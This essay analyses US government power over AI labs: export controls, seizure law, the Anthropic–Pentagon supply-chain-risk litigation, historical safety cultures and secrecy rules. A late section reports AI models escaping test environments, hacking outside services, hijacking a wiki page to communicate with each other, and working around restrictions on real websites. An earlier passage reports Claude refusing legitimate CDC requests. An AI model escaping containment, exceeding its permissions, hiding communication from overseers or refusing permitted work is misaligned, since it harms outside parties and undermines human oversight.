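The US government can force an AI lab to withdraw its models. In June, a government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly released version of Mythos 5. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave no evidence or details of the jailbreak that worried it.

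A company has few ways to fight an export-control order. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a lab would probably need a constitutional argument.

The government cannot use export controls to make a lab hand over a model or remove its safeguards. Export controls also don't cover sales to Americans. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but it also affected American customers because Anthropic could not be sure which users were foreign. Under a similar directive, a lab that checked every user's nationality could keep its American customers, but its foreign staff still could not work on the restricted models.

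### Seizing the company

On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman argued that they could not do without steel. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

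Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorized this seizure. When Congress wrote a law on national strikes in 1947, it considered giving the government power to seize plants and decided against it. Truman also relied on his position as commander in chief, but Black wrote that keeping factories running during labor disputes was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

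Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. He put Truman in the last category. The three dissenters thought a president could keep a defense program going in an emergency until Congress decided what to do, and Truman had promised to accept its decision.

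Truman had a legal alternative in the Defense Production Act, which then included a power to requisition property, but his lawyers called that power "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let it expire in 1953, which is a serious problem for Ackerman's plan to seize the labs under the Act. A section of the 1948 draft law still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. But Congress wrote that section for factories making goods exclusively for the armed forces, and a lab could argue that a general-purpose AI model is not such a product.

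*Youngstown* therefore protects a lab from a president who acts alone, but not from Congress. A frightened Congress could authorize a takeover within days, as it authorized enormous spending in spring 2020.

Even then, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners, normally the company's market value. Taking over a company only for the length of an emergency would cost less, but could still be expensive. In the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the laundry could not serve its usual customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that rent for the plant was not enough and that the owners could also claim for the value of the customer routes they had lost. A lab that worked only for the government for a year would have a similar but much larger claim.

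The government would probably still have to pay if it copied a lab's model weights without taking over the company. The Supreme Court decided in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But the government can take property first and pay later, after a lawsuit, so the duty to pay would not stop it from acting quickly.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

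Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Anthropic dispute. Anthropic let defense and intelligence agencies use Claude for tasks it forbade to ordinary customers, such as some offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not object at first, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

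In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. It also argued that AI surveillance could invade Americans' privacy in ways lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law was not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

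The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier could forbid a lawful military operation. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose. If so, the dispute was mostly about who would decide how Claude could be used in the future.

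On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

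Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Pentagon produced its formal justification, a four-page memo by Michael, on the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

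They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file two cases because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

### Two courts, two answers

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In April the appeals court declined to pause the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed wartime procurement against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

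Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on almost every point. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling defense contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. Congress had aimed that law at hidden sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped some required steps. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

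The government's technical case had weakened by then. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's classified systems. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many suppliers of military software could do the same, and that the government had admitted Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

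Anthropic lost one of its claims, that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin cited *Youngstown* but found that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The limits on seizing a company's property therefore do little to protect a company when the government stops buying from it.

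The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The argument over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. He also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

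Much depended on how the court read the word "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, the majority took it to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, so Anthropic's reasons for restricting Claude didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon disliked would now count as a risk.

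The two rulings conflict less on the supply-chain laws than they seem to. The 2010 law refers to an "adversary" and the 2018 law refers more broadly to "any person", so Anthropic could fall outside the first and inside the second. But the judges cannot both be right about why the government acted. Lin thought it wanted to punish a critic, while Katsas thought it wanted a contract term.

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army cannot depend on software that may refuse an order, and that elected officials should decide how to fight a war. That is a good reason to stop buying Claude but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because the company had offered to help the Pentagon stop using it. The government replied that Anthropic could still enter military systems as a subcontractor. This is a fair concern, but Lin pointed out that Michael never mentioned it in his memo and that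 ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors.

Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its terms openly and the Pentagon had accepted them for nearly two years. Its weak point is that refusals come from training as well as from contracts. Government lawyers repeatedly raised an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some legitimate requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Still, a commander who knew about it might reasonably worry about the next version of the military model. Henderson's reading of "manipulate" seems more natural, since the word appears in a list that starts with sabotage.

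On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

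If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon still won't be able to force a lab to work for it. But if it dislikes any supplier's terms, it will be able to threaten that supplier with a label that scares off other customers.

### Pressure without an order

These powers make it harder for labs to refuse a polite request, such as the June order on early access to new models. The White House withdrew an earlier version in late May, which The Cairo Review takes as a sign that officials disagreed about how closely to work with the labs. The Cairo Review also believes that officials, intelligence agencies, the lab and its cloud provider improvised the Fable 5 decision, and expects the confusion to strengthen the case for a formal review process.

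The White House Accord of 29 September, which led to the December deadlines for safety teams and outside auditors, also relies on promises. If a company breaks them, the Federal Trade Commission could still sue it for misleading consumers, and shareholders could sue a listed company for misleading them about its safety work.

The companies signed the Accord four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation. There is no evidence that the ruling persuaded any of them to sign, and some may have wanted common standards. But by then every lab had seen that a public quarrel with the administration could lead to such a designation.

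Congress has only drafted legislation on taking over AI labs. A bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review describes this as early contingency planning, not a policy about to take effect. But by Jackson's reasoning, a law authorizing a takeover would move a president from the weakest legal position to the strongest.

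### What force cannot secure

The government could win every court case and still end up with a lab that no longer leads the field. In a later stage of jhallard's imaginary clash, the Pentagon forces Anthropic to retrain a model that refuses military work. The company obeys, but employees stop working late and start producing paperwork to protect themselves, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment, because they object most. Their colleagues have to take over systems that only the researchers who left fully understood.

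They also take their unwritten know-how with them. jhallard describes training a frontier model as partly luck and judgment, with experiments that succeed or fail for reasons nobody can explain at first. That know-how is hard to buy. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not caught up with the leading American labs.

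Meanwhile, the lab's rivals keep improving their models. Labs use their own models to write code, so a lab that falls behind also has worse tools for catching up. In jhallard's example, investors then become nervous, and the government has to guarantee the lab's debts and asks for board seats and more classified work in return. Security clearances divide the staff, and progress slows further.

Some of this looks too pessimistic. Anthropic's actual clash with the Pentagon did not scare off investors, who went on to put a record sum into its stock offering. This is only a partial test, because Lin's injunction blocked many of the government's measures from late March and nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model. Staff might also accept more control in a real emergency, as the atomic scientists did during World War II.

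The harshest tools could also damage the workforce. jhallard notes that many lab employees depend on visas, so the government could use immigration rules to steer them toward companies it favored. But some might leave the country instead.

jhallard's most interesting point undercuts his own argument. Labs resist force well because they depend on perhaps a few hundred people who could walk out, but they are trying to automate much of what those people do. By late 2026 AI was already writing most of the code at the leading labs. Nobody knows whether it will replace the judgment of the best researchers as well. If it does, a lab might come to depend on about 15 executives and a largely automated research program. The government has decades of experience in dealing with executives, and it could replace them without losing the know-how that makes the lab worth controlling.

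## Would closer military ties make AI labs safer?

A government that gained control of an AI lab would also become responsible for how carefully the lab worked. Much would depend on the lab's safety culture, the habits by which people notice danger, report it and act on it even when that slows their work. People disagree about whether military backing would strengthen these habits or destroy them. There is evidence for each view, because the US government has managed dangerous technology both very well and very badly.

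### Why state backing might help or hurt

State backing might make labs safer by relieving commercial pressure. A lab that stops training for three months may lose customers and investors to a rival that carries on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead. If the state paid for the work, a lab could withstand such a pause. It could also afford stronger protection against foreign spies than any company would pay for by itself.

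But military sponsors also put pressure on labs. They have missions and deadlines, so an engineer who finds a fault has to explain why the armed forces should wait. Sponsors may treat a refusal as disloyalty. The agency that wants a weapon also tends to decide whether making it is safe, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check.

A simple rule helps to compare the two arguments. Suppose managers stop work when

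p × s × L > D

Suppose managers stop work when the expected loss to their own organization from an accident is greater than the cost of delay. Say an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the managers put its chance at 2 percent, and a delay would cost $1 billion. If their organization would bear all the harm, its expected loss is $2 billion, so they stop. If it would bear only a quarter, its expected loss is $500 million, so they carry on.

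State funding could make a lab safer by lowering D. But a military deadline raises D again, employees who are afraid to speak up keep p too low, and protection from lawsuits and regulators lowers s.

The Pentagon's contracts with the labs are far too small to lower D. The one it signed with Anthropic in 2025 was worth at most about as much as the company later sold in a day. But the Pentagon could make it expensive for Anthropic to refuse its terms. Closer ties that stop short of full funding could therefore put more pressure on the labs without relieving any they already face.

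### Rickover's reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that supervises the US Navy's nuclear engines, shows that a military program can be very careful. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, ran it from 1949 to 1982. The Navy wanted submarines that could stay underwater for months, and wanted them before the Soviet Union had any. The first, the Nautilus, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

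Rickover held one post in the Navy and another at the Atomic Energy Commission, so neither could easily overrule him. When the Navy tried to retire him in 1953, his supporters in Congress kept him in place. He interviewed every officer who wanted to run a reactor, and those he accepted trained on working reactors on land before they went to sea. Examiners tested each crew about once a year, and a crew that failed could lose permission to operate its reactor. Rickover's representatives at shipyards and factories reported directly to him, and captains wrote to him about their problems.

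Rickover was also willing to give up a more advanced design. The second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, had a reactor cooled with liquid sodium, and its steam system leaked. He replaced the reactor with the water-cooled type that the Nautilus used.

The U.S. Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident or a release of radiation that harmed anyone. This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American regulators want reactor designs to expect less than one large meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet that only just met that standard would expect 0.7 meltdowns in 7,000 reactor-years, and would have about an even chance of having none. The Soviet navy is a better comparison, because it had similar aims and was in a similar hurry. Eight sailors on the submarine K-19 died within weeks of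 a reactor leak in 1961, and a reactor explosion during refueling killed ten men in 1985.

Strict rules also carried risks. In 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank with 129 men, probably after a pipe leaked and the reactor shut down. Rickover's procedure for restarting a reactor was slow, and he shortened it afterwards.

The Navy had selfish reasons to be careful with reactors, so s was high in the rule above. Its sailors slept a few yards from the reactors, and after one bad accident foreign ports might have turned away every nuclear ship.

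### Hanford and Rocky Flats

The plants that made plutonium for bombs were run for the same government, but many of the people they endangered lived off-site and didn't know about the danger.

Hanford, in Washington State, dissolved spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. This released iodine-131, which settles on grass, gets into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the fuel for another 24 days cuts the release to an eighth. In 1945 the Army wanted plutonium too urgently to wait. Hanford released roughly 730,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957, most of it in the first few years, compared with about 20 curies from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

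In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive material, which is harder to defend than wartime haste. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air, so the operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days. Thousands of curies of radioactive material drifted over nearby towns, and the government did not tell residents until 1986. Hanford also left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and officials think more than a third of the tanks have leaked. Cleaning up the site will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

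Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores from 1952. A fire in 1957 burned through the filters that kept plutonium inside the building, and another in 1969 nearly burned through a roof. Drums of waste oil leaked plutonium into the soil for years. On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, looking for environmental crimes. The plant belonged to another part of the federal government, the Department of Energy. The department had admitted in a 1986 memo that some of the plant's waste facilities were illegal, yet it went on paying performance bonuses to Rockwell, the contractor. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten charges in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

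James Ramey of the Atomic Energy Commission argued in the 1960s that a fixed fee gave contractors no reason to cut corners on safety. By the 1980s, Rockwell's fee was no longer fixed, and its customer cared more about producing bomb cores than about handling waste.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage and to regulate nuclear power. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts doubted that the emergency cooling systems in power reactors would work, and critics accused it of suppressing such doubts. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development, had moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to a new type he wanted to build. Shaw had trained under Rickover, so strict engineering habits were not enough to protect safety research.

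In October 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety of civilian reactors. Research, promotion and the weapons plants went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulator had no authority over the weapons plants. Hanford and Rocky Flats operated much as before until the 1980s, when courts and other agencies began applying environmental law to them.

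A separate regulator cannot be the whole explanation for good safety, though, because Naval Reactors regulates itself.

### The Challenger launch

NASA had as much to lose from an accident as the Navy did, yet it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, but they found a damaged ring after a flight in 1981. They analyzed it and decided that there was enough margin, and NASA flew again. Each safe return made the damage look more ordinary, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. This is more worrying than if they had broken the rules, because stricter obedience would not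 have helped.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA's mistake was mainly in its estimate of p, the probability of an accident.

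After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigators cited Naval Reactors as a model. NASA managers responsible for the schedule could also waive technical requirements, whereas the engineers who set requirements at Naval Reactors did not command the submarines. Managers at Naval Reactors also asked for a dissenting opinion when nobody offered one, and the office had trained more than 5,000 of its people in the lessons of Challenger, the first shuttle NASA lost.

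| Program | Who an accident would hurt first | Who could stop the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | The crew and the Navy | Engineers who did not command the ships | No reactor accident, by the Navy's account |
| Hanford and Rocky Flats | Workers and neighbors | The agency that wanted the plutonium | Lasting contamination |
| Civilian reactors before 1974 | The public | The agency promoting nuclear power | Neglected safety research |
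| Space shuttle | The astronauts and NASA | Managers with a launch schedule | 14 deaths in two accidents |

The state paid for almost everything in three of these programs, but only the Navy's was safe. The Navy would have suffered from its own mistakes, and it gave power to engineers who wanted to hear about problems. NASA would also have suffered from its mistakes, but it didn't give such engineers power. The weapons plants had neither of the Navy's advantages.

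These are only a few cases, and the successful one, the Navy's reactor program, had an unusually forceful leader. The Navy also used the same basic reactor type for decades, so it could learn from small faults, whereas AI labs replace their best models every few months. An AI lab is closer to Hanford than to a submarine in one respect, since a dangerous model could do most of its harm to people outside the lab.

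### A government AI project on paper

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should put all work on AGI into one project, but asks how it could reduce the risks if it did. One clear advantage is that such a project could set a single list of danger thresholds and stop when a model crossed one, without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it.

Under one plan, even a junior engineer who suspected, for example, that a model in training was trying to break out of its test environment could have the run stopped at once by calling a designated person. That person would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If they could not settle the matter, a board would decide whether to resume. Toyota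 similarly lets any worker on its factory lines stop production.

The project would also have to pause at fixed points, such as before training, before using a finished model internally and before giving it new permissions. At each point, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

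Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create this board, fill it with civilian experts on AI risk and make its decisions binding. The proposal is partly modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress set up in 1988 to oversee nuclear weapons plants. That board can inspect the plants and make recommendations, but the Department of Energy can reject them.

Several of her other proposals address the problem that led to the Challenger launch. Employees could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative. The team that estimates the risk would be separate from the people who decide how much risk to accept. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its own research, so that human reviewers could keep up.

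A government project would still have foreign rivals. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. She therefore wants a separate intelligence unit whose staff would have no reason to exaggerate China's progress. She also wants a national laboratory to work out how countries could verify an agreement to slow down.

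She admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. That pause is the hardest part of the plan to believe, because a president who had started the project to beat China would have a strong motive to overrule the board or replace its members. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause.

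### The labs' own record in 2026

Private labs sometimes pause training over safety problems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

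OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to stop the activity, much as in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan.

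A month later, on 20 September, a research model also got out, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, the date given in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It now bars internet access during frontier training. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described keeping models in closed-off environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them.

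OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

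OpenAI paused twice without state money, which is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure makes pauses impossible. It did not wait for its rivals, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a joint pause, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But each pause lasted two weeks or less and came only after a model had escaped. Nobody knows whether a lab would stop for six months over a risk that had not yet caused any damage.

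OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a wiki page to communicate with each other, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons. The dismissals may make others less willing to speak up.

Most of the other incidents that became public that autumn did little damage. OpenAI's agents found developer keys for a Department of Education website and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Transluce, which evaluates AI models, said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried to hack the education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

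In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar behavior by Claude, which had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model offered a police department information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

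Vaughan's study is a good reason not to take much comfort from the word "minimal", because NASA's damaged O-rings also had no impact until one failed. Unlike NASA, though, Anthropic published its small incidents and changed its practice after them.

### Has defense work changed safety inside a lab?

There is very little public evidence that military work has made AI labs either safer or less safe. OpenAI attributes its new safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and its models' growing skill at hacking, and does not mention any Pentagon requirement. By October, Anthropic had lost nearly all its Pentagon work, while OpenAI had gained more. Yet both companies had agents misbehave on government websites and responded by restricting internet access. Two companies in one autumn are too little evidence to settle the question, but if military work had a large effect, the two would probably have differed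 more clearly.

The most direct sign of pressure is the Pentagon's request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected. Even if OpenAI had agreed, refusing fewer military requests would not necessarily have made its models harder to contain during training.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of how a military sponsor treats refusals. The company's doubts about autonomous weapons were partly technical, but they still led the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. Engineers at other labs could reasonably conclude that voicing such doubts is risky, though nobody has shown that any of them kept quiet as a result.

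Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the labs forecasting their own models' risks for the Pentagon, and she thinks the models' recent break-ins strengthen the case for independent assessments. Without them, the Pentagon and the labs would be judging a project they both want to succeed.

The government has also given little sign that it would use its control to slow a lab down. Around the time OpenAI announced its September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. He was talking about national policy, not one company's training run, and IANS reports that the White House did direct AI firms to secure their systems. But if the state had controlled OpenAI then, the lab's researchers might have had to ask an administration that wanted to keep going for permission to stop.

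## What happens to secrecy and public oversight?

If an administration refused to let a lab pause, the public might not hear about it for years. Residents near Hanford did not learn about the radioactive release of December 1949 for more than 35 years. AI labs already keep many commercial secrets. Classified work adds official secrecy, which courts can enforce with prison terms. This secrecy tends to spread well beyond the original contract.

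### From one contract to a whole field

The US government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. It therefore normally can't classify research that a lab pays for itself, but this changes once the lab accepts classified work. Engineers on the project need security clearances, which foreign staff generally cannot get, and they make a lifelong promise to protect what they learn. They work in rooms and on networks that the government has approved. If they test a model on secret data, the results are usually secret too. They must also show the government anything they later write on the subject before they publish it.

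Secrecy rules could hinder safety research. Suppose an engineer tests a model on intelligence reports and notices that it hides its mistakes. The public version may well have the same fault, but the engineer cannot publish the evidence or even describe it to an uncleared colleague who could fix it. The colleague might still find the fault by testing the model on ordinary documents, if someone thought to look. No lab has reported such a case, but the same rules would make one hard to report.

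The government can also impose secrecy on inventors who have never worked for it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office passes sensitive applications to defense agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An inventor who breaks the order risks two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation, but secrecy makes it hard to prove what an invention would have earned.

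At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. None of the 356 were imposed on private inventors without government ties, compared with 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018. The recent rise therefore seems to come from work linked to the government, mostly the Navy and the Air Force. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the current criteria for secrecy orders are not public, and the figures do not show how many orders concern AI.

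The Act probably matters less to frontier labs than classified contracts do. A lab that treats its training methods as trade secrets never sends them to the patent office, so there is no application to withhold.

### Inventors who could not see the evidence

Governments have also used secrecy against the inventors whose work they wanted. *Analog Superpowers* (Epstein, 2025) follows two British inventors, Arthur Pollen and Harold Isherwood, who built a machine for aiming naval guns before the First World War. A shell fired at long range takes so long to land that gunners have to predict where the enemy ship will be. The ship's distance and direction keep changing, and each affects how fast the other changes. The machine calculated both continuously, and Epstein considers it an early analog computer.

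The British Admiralty broke with the inventors and used a system designed by one of its own officers, Frederic Dreyer, which Epstein regards as an inferior copy. It also declared knowledge of the subject a state secret, which limited Pollen's freedom to sell his machine elsewhere. Epstein says U.S. naval officers passed information about the machine to two American contractors. In April 1918 the Navy agreed to indemnify one of them, Ford Instrument.

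Pollen and Isherwood eventually won compensation in Britain but did much worse in America. When they sued the US government, the Navy refused to let them see its latest equipment, so they could not prove that it contained their invention. In 1937 the court accepted the refusal as serving "the public good" and presumed that officials had acted in good faith. The inventors then sued Ford Instrument and faced the same obstacle.

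The Navy also had legal motives for secrecy. In September 1940 the British scientist Henry Tizard was in Washington to exchange military secrets. He wrote in his diary that an American admiral, William Furlong, was reluctant to give Britain full details of the Ford device. Furlong worried that the information might reach the two inventors and help them in court.

In a review of Epstein's *Analog Superpowers*, Oh (2025) points out that historians still argue about whether Dreyer and the American firms copied the machine. Oh thinks Epstein's main argument holds either way, because it concerns the legal doctrines that governments developed to control such inventions. One of these is the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of court. The Supreme Court formally recognized it in 1953, in a case about a military plane crash, and accepted the Air Force's claim without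 reading the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, contained evidence of poor maintenance but no important secrets.

An AI lab could face the same difficulty. To claim compensation for copied model weights, it would have to prove that the government had copied them, and the evidence might be on a classified network.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act goes further than ordinary classification by making information about nuclear weapons secret wherever it comes from. Goodale (1979) explained in *Born Classified* that the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or had ever classified it. A writer who worked out a weapon design alone could still break the law by publishing it.

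The government tested this power in 1979, when a small magazine, The Progressive, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the technical parts. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, writing, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends, and only five countries then had the weapon.

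Warren's main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that he might help cause by wrongly allowing it.

This is a serious argument, but it could justify suppressing almost anything about a sufficiently terrible weapon, because Warren never estimated how far the article would raise the chance of a war. The experts also disagreed about the facts. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article's main concepts were not in the public literature, while other scientists, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*, said it contained no real secret.

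*The H-Bomb Case* records that the ban lasted six months and nineteen days. The government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter with much the same information, and The Progressive printed the article that November. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Congress has passed no such law for AI, and it would have trouble deciding what one should cover. A hydrogen bomb design has hardly any civilian use, but the methods that make a model better at cyberattack often make it better at ordinary programming too. A rule broad enough to cover the dangerous knowledge would probably also cover much of a large civilian industry's everyday work.

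### How the cryptographers kept publishing

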